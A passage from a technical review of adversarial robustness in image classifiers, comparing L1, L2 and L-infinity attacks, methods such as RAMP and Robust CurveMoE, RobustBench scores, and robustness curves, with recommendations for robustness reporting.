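The first-order approximation explains why L2 is so seldom the difficult norm. If g is the gradient of the loss, the attacks raise the loss by ε∞‖g‖₁ in L-infinity, ε₂‖g‖₂ in L2 and ε₁‖g‖∞ in L1, where each ε is the budget for that norm. For any gradient, ‖g‖₂² is at most ‖g‖₁ × ‖g‖∞. It follows that the stronger of the L-infinity and L1 attacks always gains at least

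√(ε₁ε∞) × ‖g‖₂.

With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L-infinity, √(ε₁ε∞) is 0.61. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 is smaller than this, so an L2 attack can't gain more than the stronger of the other two attacks, and a network that resists both of them should also resist it.

In an experiment that tests this prediction, Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on L1 and L-infinity attacks but not L2 attacks. It was 64.9% accurate under L2 attacks of size up to 0.5, compared with 65.5% for a network they trained on L2 attacks alone.

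As expected, the prediction fails when the L2 budget is well above 0.61. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) tested networks with an L2 budget of 1.5 and the usual budgets for the other norms. A ResNet-18 trained only on L1 and L-infinity attacks was 25.5% accurate under L2 attacks, far below its accuracy under attacks in the other two norms. RAMP's own method, trained on L2 and L-infinity attacks, reached 37.2%. Whether L2 or L-infinity attacks are more dangerous for a given network therefore depends on the L2 budget.

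### RAMP and the methods of 2026

RAMP trains mainly against the two norms that conflict most. At the usual budgets, Jiang and Singh choose L-infinity and L1, and say that these two balls have the largest volumes. The L2 ball should have the second-largest volume, ahead of the L1 ball, but the first-order argument supports their choice.

The first of RAMP's two parts addresses the conflict between norms. It creates two attacked versions of each image, one per norm, and trains on the more harmful one. If the network classifies the first version correctly, a penalty encourages it to give similar class probabilities to the second. The penalty is meant to preserve the network's existing robustness in one norm while it learns to resist attacks in the other.

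The second part of RAMP addresses the loss of clean accuracy. In each round, RAMP trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, then compares how the weights in each layer changed. If the two changes point in broadly similar directions, it adds part of the clean change to the adversarial one. If they point in opposing directions, it discards the clean change.

When Jiang and Singh trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for the max strategy and 43.9% for MSD. These gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs. They reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10 by adapting a larger network that had already been trained against L-infinity attacks with extra data. On ImageNet, RAMP reached 29.1% with a transformer, compared with 23.4% for E-AT, an earlier method that randomly picks an L1 or L-infinity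 attack for each batch of images.

*S2O* (Jin, Yi et al., 2026) adds a penalty to RAMP that discourages correlations among a network's weights. The paper derives this penalty from a bound on how well robustness carries over from training images to new ones. With an L-infinity budget of 2/255, union accuracy on a ResNet-18 rose from 59.1% to 59.9%. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 1.5, it rose from 37.1% to 37.5%. The first two scores are much higher because the L-infinity attack is only a quarter as large, so they aren't an improvement on the 53.3% result.

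The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, can matter more than these refinements. Yan and colleagues trained networks with several optimisers, using E-AT's random choice of norm. On a ResNet-18, union accuracy was 40.4% with stochastic gradient descent, the standard choice, 39.3% with a newer optimiser called Muon and 36.5% with AdamW. On a much larger convolutional network, union accuracy was 39.2% with Muon and 36.5% with stochastic gradient descent. Robustness could also collapse late in training. The larger network trained with Muon fell from 47.7% accuracy under L1 attacks in its best earlier version to 11.1% in its final version.

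All these methods put robustness to every norm into one set of weights. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, instead use several sets and let the network choose among them for each image. They first train one network against L1 attacks and another against L-infinity attacks, with weights θ₁ and θ₂. They then connect the two with a curve through the space of possible weights:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂, with t from 0 to 1.

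Training keeps the endpoints fixed and adjusts only ω, which bends the curve. At each step, Zhang and Wang pick a random t and use MSD to attack the network whose weights are φ(t), so that every network along the curve becomes fairly robust.

Zhang and Wang select several networks from the curve as "experts" and keep separate versions of only the layers that matter most to robustness. Small routing components then choose an expert at each of those layers. An attacker could try to steer an image towards an expert that is weak in the relevant norm, so they exclude networks that do too badly in any norm. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method they tested, and on ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, it was 2.1 points higher. The earlier methods included MSD.

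Along the curve between the L1-trained and L-infinity-trained networks, robustness to each of these attacks was highest near the endpoint trained on it. L2 robustness peaked at two points in between, even though neither endpoint was trained on L2 attacks.

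## Do standard robustness scores understate the danger of L-infinity attacks?

A standard robustness score is a network's accuracy under attacks in one norm at one radius. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank adversarially trained networks by such scores, using AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four main parts: two versions of PGD with different losses, FAB, and Square Attack, which does not use gradients. An image counts towards the score only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

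These are the top entries in RobustBench's published tables for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Images | Limit on the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The newest networks in these rankings date from 2024, so better ones may exist. RobustBench has no L2 ranking for ImageNet.

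On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget allows perturbations less than a third as long, measured in L2, as the L-infinity budget does, so the higher L2 score doesn't mean that L2 attacks are easier to resist in general. The best L2 network is a large WideResNet, and the same architecture trained by the same method for L-infinity scores 70.69% against L-infinity attacks.

Even at a fixed norm and radius, the score depends on the attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28% for one CIFAR-10 network and ranks it the most robust in L-infinity. *RobustBench* (Croce et al.) reports 73.10% for the same network and ranks it second. Its figure is probably lower because it also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular network and is meant to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

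A single score also covers only one radius and one norm. It counts an image that barely crosses the decision boundary the same as one the network mislabels with near certainty.

### The accuracy results of Garaev and colleagues

Garaev and colleagues tested two adversarially trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, and their results show how misleading an L2 score can be on its own.

| Attack | L2-trained | L-infinity-trained |
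|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 87% |
| L2 PGD, 0.25, 1,000 steps | 82% | 81% |
| L2 PGD, 0.5, 100 steps | 75% | 66% |
| L-infinity PGD, 0.025, 5 steps | 54% | 68% |
| FGSM, 0.025 | 62% | 72% |

Someone who tested the L2-trained network only against L2 attacks of size 0.25 would see 82% accuracy and might think it safe. A five-step L-infinity attack lowers its accuracy to 54%, and a longer search would probably lower it further. This result is the strongest support for the warning about a false sense of security.

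But the L-infinity budget of 0.025 allows perturbations 5.5 times as long as the L2 budget of 0.25 does. On the L-infinity-trained network, doubling the L2 budget to 0.5 reverses the order, with the L2 attack leaving 66% accuracy and the L-infinity attack 68%. The L2 perturbations are still only about a third as long as the L-infinity budget allows. The two attacks use different numbers of steps, which could account for a gap this small.

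The gap between the norms is also small on the ResNet-18s that Garaev and colleagues trained themselves. The L-infinity-trained model was 57% accurate under L-infinity PGD and 55% under L2 PGD. The L2-trained model was 61% accurate under L-infinity PGD and 64% under L2 PGD. Garaev and colleagues don't state the budgets for these tests.

Evidence in an appendix looks much stronger. An L-infinity-trained Inception V3 network was 94% accurate on clean images. L2 PGD with a budget of 45 lowered its accuracy only to 90%, while FGSM with a budget of 0.025 lowered it to 79%. For the network's 224-by-224-pixel images, the L2 budget allows a perturbation more than four times as long as the L-infinity budget does, so the L-infinity attack seems to do more damage with a shorter perturbation.

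The L2 search must have failed, however, because a single L2 step of length 0.25 lowered the same network's accuracy to 83%, and an attacker with a budget of 45 could take that same step. The L-infinity search also fell short. Its PGD attack left accuracy at 38%, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which would lower accuracy to about 10% on ten equally common classes.

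Garaev and colleagues list an L2 budget of 0.25 for DeepFool and report 13% accuracy for the L2-trained ResNet-50, but that accuracy almost certainly doesn't correspond to a budget of 0.25. DeepFool continues until the label changes, and its perturbations on this network had an average L2 norm of 1.37. Under PGD with a budget of 0.25, the same network was 82% accurate.

### The robust-features test

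Garaev and colleagues first noticed the difference between L2 and L-infinity attacks while testing Ilyas and colleagues' hypothesis that attacks exploit non-robust features. For the test, they built a data set meant to lack such features.

1. Take an adversarially trained network, the guide. Its representation should contain mostly robust features, because its training penalised reliance on the others.
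2. For each training image x, start from a random noisy image x′.
3. Adjust x′ in small steps to reduce the distance between the guide's representations of x′ and x. Stop after a fixed number of steps.
4. Give x′ the label of x. In principle, x′ now has the robust features of x, while its other features come from the random start and say nothing about the label.
5. Train a new network of the same architecture on these images in the ordinary way.

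They did this once with the L2-trained ResNet-50 as the guide and once with the L-infinity-trained one.

| Attack on the new network | L2-trained guide | L-infinity-trained guide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 73% |
| L2 PGD, 0.25, 1,000 steps | 48% | 41% |
| L2 PGD, 0.5, 100 steps | 20% | 20% |
| L-infinity PGD, 0.025, 5 steps | 17% | 16% |

The method's 48% accuracy is a large improvement, since L2 PGD at 0.25 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 86% of images. But much of this protection disappears under the L-infinity attack, and Garaev and colleagues conclude that attacks exploit more than non-robust features.

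One could object that the L-infinity attack was too large in L2 distance for a fair test with the L2-trained guide. That guide was trained against L2 changes of up to 0.5, and features that withstand those need not withstand the attack's changes of 1.39. The L-infinity-trained guide avoids this problem because its training budget of 0.03 was larger than the test budget. It kept 68% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, but the new network kept only 16%, so the guide's robustness did not carry over.

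The new networks also fail under a larger L2 attack, though. Doubling the L2 budget to 0.5 lowers their accuracy to 20%, almost as low as under an L-infinity attack whose perturbations can be nearly three times as long. The experiment is therefore better evidence against training on "robust" data than for the claim that L-infinity attacks are particularly dangerous.

It doesn't refute the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues either. The guides are only partly robust, so their representations probably include some non-robust features. Step 3 would copy these features into the new images, and a network trained on those images in the ordinary way could then rely on them again.

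### How far past the boundary?

Garaev and colleagues also plotted the loss of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with and without an attack. The loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With ten classes, p is between 0.1 and 0.5 when the correct class ties with another for the highest score, so the loss at the decision boundary is between 0.69 and 2.3. Any image with a loss above 2.3 is misclassified. A loss of 7 means that p is about 0.001.

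The L2 attack was PGD with a budget of 0.5 and ten steps, and the L-infinity attack was PGD with a budget of 0.05 and five steps. On the ordinary network, both attacks pushed most images to a high loss. On the adversarially trained networks, the L2 attack left most images at a low loss, with a long flat tail of higher losses. The L-infinity attack produced a peak near the maximum loss and smaller peaks at low losses, so many images had gone far past the decision boundary. Robust accuracy alone would not show this.

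The comparison again favours the L-infinity attack. Its budget allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 2.77, which is 5.5 times the L2 budget. It is also two-thirds larger than the 0.03 budget used in L-infinity training, whereas the L2 attack has the same budget in testing as in training. An adversarially trained network is likely to do worse against perturbations larger than those it trained on.

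Loss is also an imperfect measure of how far an image has crossed the boundary. Doubling all of a network's scores raises the loss of badly misclassified images but doesn't move the boundary. The histograms can show which of two attacks affected a network more, but a higher loss on one network than on another may only reflect the scale of the scores.

### Is L-infinity really neglected?

Researchers mostly test robustness in L-infinity. Of the 186 networks that Bunzel took from RobustBench, 166 have L-infinity scores and only 20 have L2 scores. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 as RobustBench's most commonly reported task. If researchers mostly tested in L2 instead, their scores would hide the weaknesses that Garaev and colleagues describe.

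The standard test is also harsher than the attack behind the warning. Garaev and colleagues got their 54% figure using five steps of PGD with a budget of 0.025, or 6.4/255, while the standard test uses a larger budget and four stronger attacks. Standard scores would therefore understate the danger of L-infinity attacks only for a developer who looked at L2 scores alone and ignored the usual benchmark.

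A network with a high L-infinity score can still have other weaknesses. Croce and colleagues give an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74% of them correctly, while three L-infinity-trained networks classified between 22% and 39% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, but L2 training may help more than L-infinity training. In the ranking for such corruptions, a WideResNet-70-16 has 88.2% accuracy with L2 training and 82.8% with L-infinity training.

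L-infinity-trained networks can also label images differently than people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two L-infinity-trained ImageNet networks strongly disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels. On pictures designed to make the networks disagree, each network's labels matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time.

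The average agreement had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with whichever label a person chooses. A better test is how 17 other robust networks, which Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures, labeled them. These networks agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The study included no L2-trained networks, so it can't show whether the choice of norm matters.

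### Auto-ART and the L1 weakness

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which presents a software framework for testing networks in several norms, is the most direct attempt to measure what an L-infinity score leaves out. Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Their average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 percentage points below their L-infinity accuracy, and their accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. Accuracy was lowest under L1 for all four networks whose results Talluri plots separately.

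These figures are hard to interpret because Talluri doesn't say which budgets produced them. The listed settings include L2 budgets from 0.1 to 2, L1 budgets from 1 to 10 and L-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.3. Almost any drop is possible, depending on which budgets are chosen. The framework also covers "semantic" and "spatial" changes to an image, and it isn't clear whether the averages include them.

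A rough calculation suggests that the budgets were not the usual ones. If the average covers L-infinity, L2 and L1, and L1 is always the weakest, then L-infinity contributes a drop of zero and L1 a drop of 23.5. L2 must then contribute 13.4 for the average to be 12.3. But L-infinity-trained networks are usually more accurate under L2 attacks at 0.5 than under L-infinity attacks at 8/255. The L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 of Maini and colleagues, for example, was 57.3% accurate under L2 attacks and 50.7% under L-infinity attacks. Talluri must have used a larger L2 budget or included other kinds of attack.

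Talluri's paper also contains reporting errors. The abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points, but the results section gives it as 11.2. Three of the ten reference scores don't match RobustBench. For one network, Talluri lists an L-infinity accuracy of 71.07%, but the correct figure is 63.35%, and 71.07% is RobustBench's figure for a different network.

The attacks also differ in strength. Talluri used three attacks in L-infinity, two in L2 and one in L1. A weak search makes a network look more robust, so the L1 weakness could be larger than measured.

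Maini and colleagues provide better evidence for that weakness. Their L-infinity-trained network was only 16.0% accurate under L1 attacks with the usual budget of 12. Garaev and colleagues missed the weakness when they ran L1 attacks with a budget of only 0.5. They found no loss of accuracy and described their networks as reasonably stable in that norm.

So the exact size of Talluri's drops deserves little weight, but their direction is probably right. It counts against the claim of Garaev and colleagues, because Talluri started from L-infinity scores and the weakness those scores missed was mainly to L1 attacks.

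### Robustness curves

A report can avoid depending on one radius by giving the error at every radius. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, define a classifier's robustness curve in a given norm as

R(ε) is the share of images x, with correct label y, for which some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y.

At ε = 0, the curve gives the ordinary error on clean images. It never falls as ε grows, and its slope at each ε shows how many images lie at that distance from the decision boundary.

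When two networks' error curves cross, the choice of radius determines which network looks more robust. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compare two small CIFAR-10 networks, one trained adversarially and the other trained with a loss designed to guarantee robustness. At an L-infinity radius of 1/255, the adversarially trained network had the lower error, 38% compared with 43%. It had the higher error at 4/255, 68% compared with 57%, and at 8/255, 92% compared with 73%. Risse and colleagues also examined 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them reported results at only one radius.

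Whether two classifiers' curves cross can depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve along the radius axis. The stretching factor from L-infinity to L2 is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which differs between classifiers, so two curves that cross under one norm may not cross under the other.

Risse and colleagues illustrate this with two linear classifiers whose curves cross in L2 but not in L-infinity. The following numerical example uses the two sets of weights from the discussion of flat boundaries. The "spread" classifier has weights (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and a stretching factor of 1.8, while the "concentrated" classifier has weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and a factor of 1. Suppose all images lie at an L2 distance of 0.2 from the spread classifier's boundary, while half lie at 0.15 and half at 0.25 from the concentrated classifier's boundary.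 In L-infinity, the concentrated classifier's distances stay the same, but the spread classifier's distance shrinks to 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. The errors at four radii are as follows.

| Radius | L2, spread | L2, concentrated | L-infinity, spread | L-infinity, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.18 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.22 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

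The spread classifier is better against L2 attacks of size 0.18 but worse at 0.22, and it is never better against L-infinity attacks. A tester with only the L-infinity curves would see no reason to prefer it, even for an application where the threat is an L2 attack of size 0.18.

When the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues place points on both sides of a parabola, all at an L2 distance of 1 from it. The L2 robustness curve jumps from 0% to 100% at a radius of 1, while the L-infinity curve climbs gradually because the points' L-infinity distances vary.

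Göpfert and colleagues also point out that the L-infinity curve is never below the L2 curve at the same radius, so proving robustness in L-infinity also proves it in L2. This is of little practical help, because robustness at 8/255 in L-infinity guarantees robustness only up to 0.031 in L2, a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

The distance between classes suggests where a robustness curve should end. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Risse and colleagues found that the closest two images of different classes were 0.27 apart in L-infinity, and the closest two in L2 were 3.61 apart. The midpoint between two such images can have only one label, so beyond half these distances, about 0.135 and 1.8, no classifier can label every image and all its perturbations correctly. The customary L-infinity budget of 8/255 is 23% of its limit, and the customary L2 budget of 0.5 is 28%. The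 L2 budget is therefore slightly larger relative to its limit, although it allows much shorter perturbations. Each limit depends on a single unusual pair, so this comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

### What a robustness report should contain

A robustness report should plot the whole curve of error against attack budget for at least L-infinity, L2 and L1, with the customary budgets marked. A minimum-norm attack such as FAB can produce an entire curve without a separate attack at each budget. Because a failed search for adversarial examples makes the error look too low, evaluators should combine several attacks and state the number of steps and restarts for each. They should also check that the measured error never falls as the budget grows, which would have exposed the failed L2 attack on the Inception network.

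For attacks run at a fixed budget, the report should add the L2 length of the perturbations actually applied. It should also measure how far the representation moved, for example by normalised displacement at a named layer, because accuracy and displacement can rank defences differently. Displacement is most useful when the attacks have the same applied length, and unlike the loss, it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

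L-infinity perturbations with a length of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 lowered the accuracy of Garaev and colleagues' L2-trained ResNet-50 to 54%. The most important missing number is the model's accuracy under a strong L2 attack of about the same length. If that accuracy were much higher than 54%, the L-infinity attack would be more dangerous at equal length.
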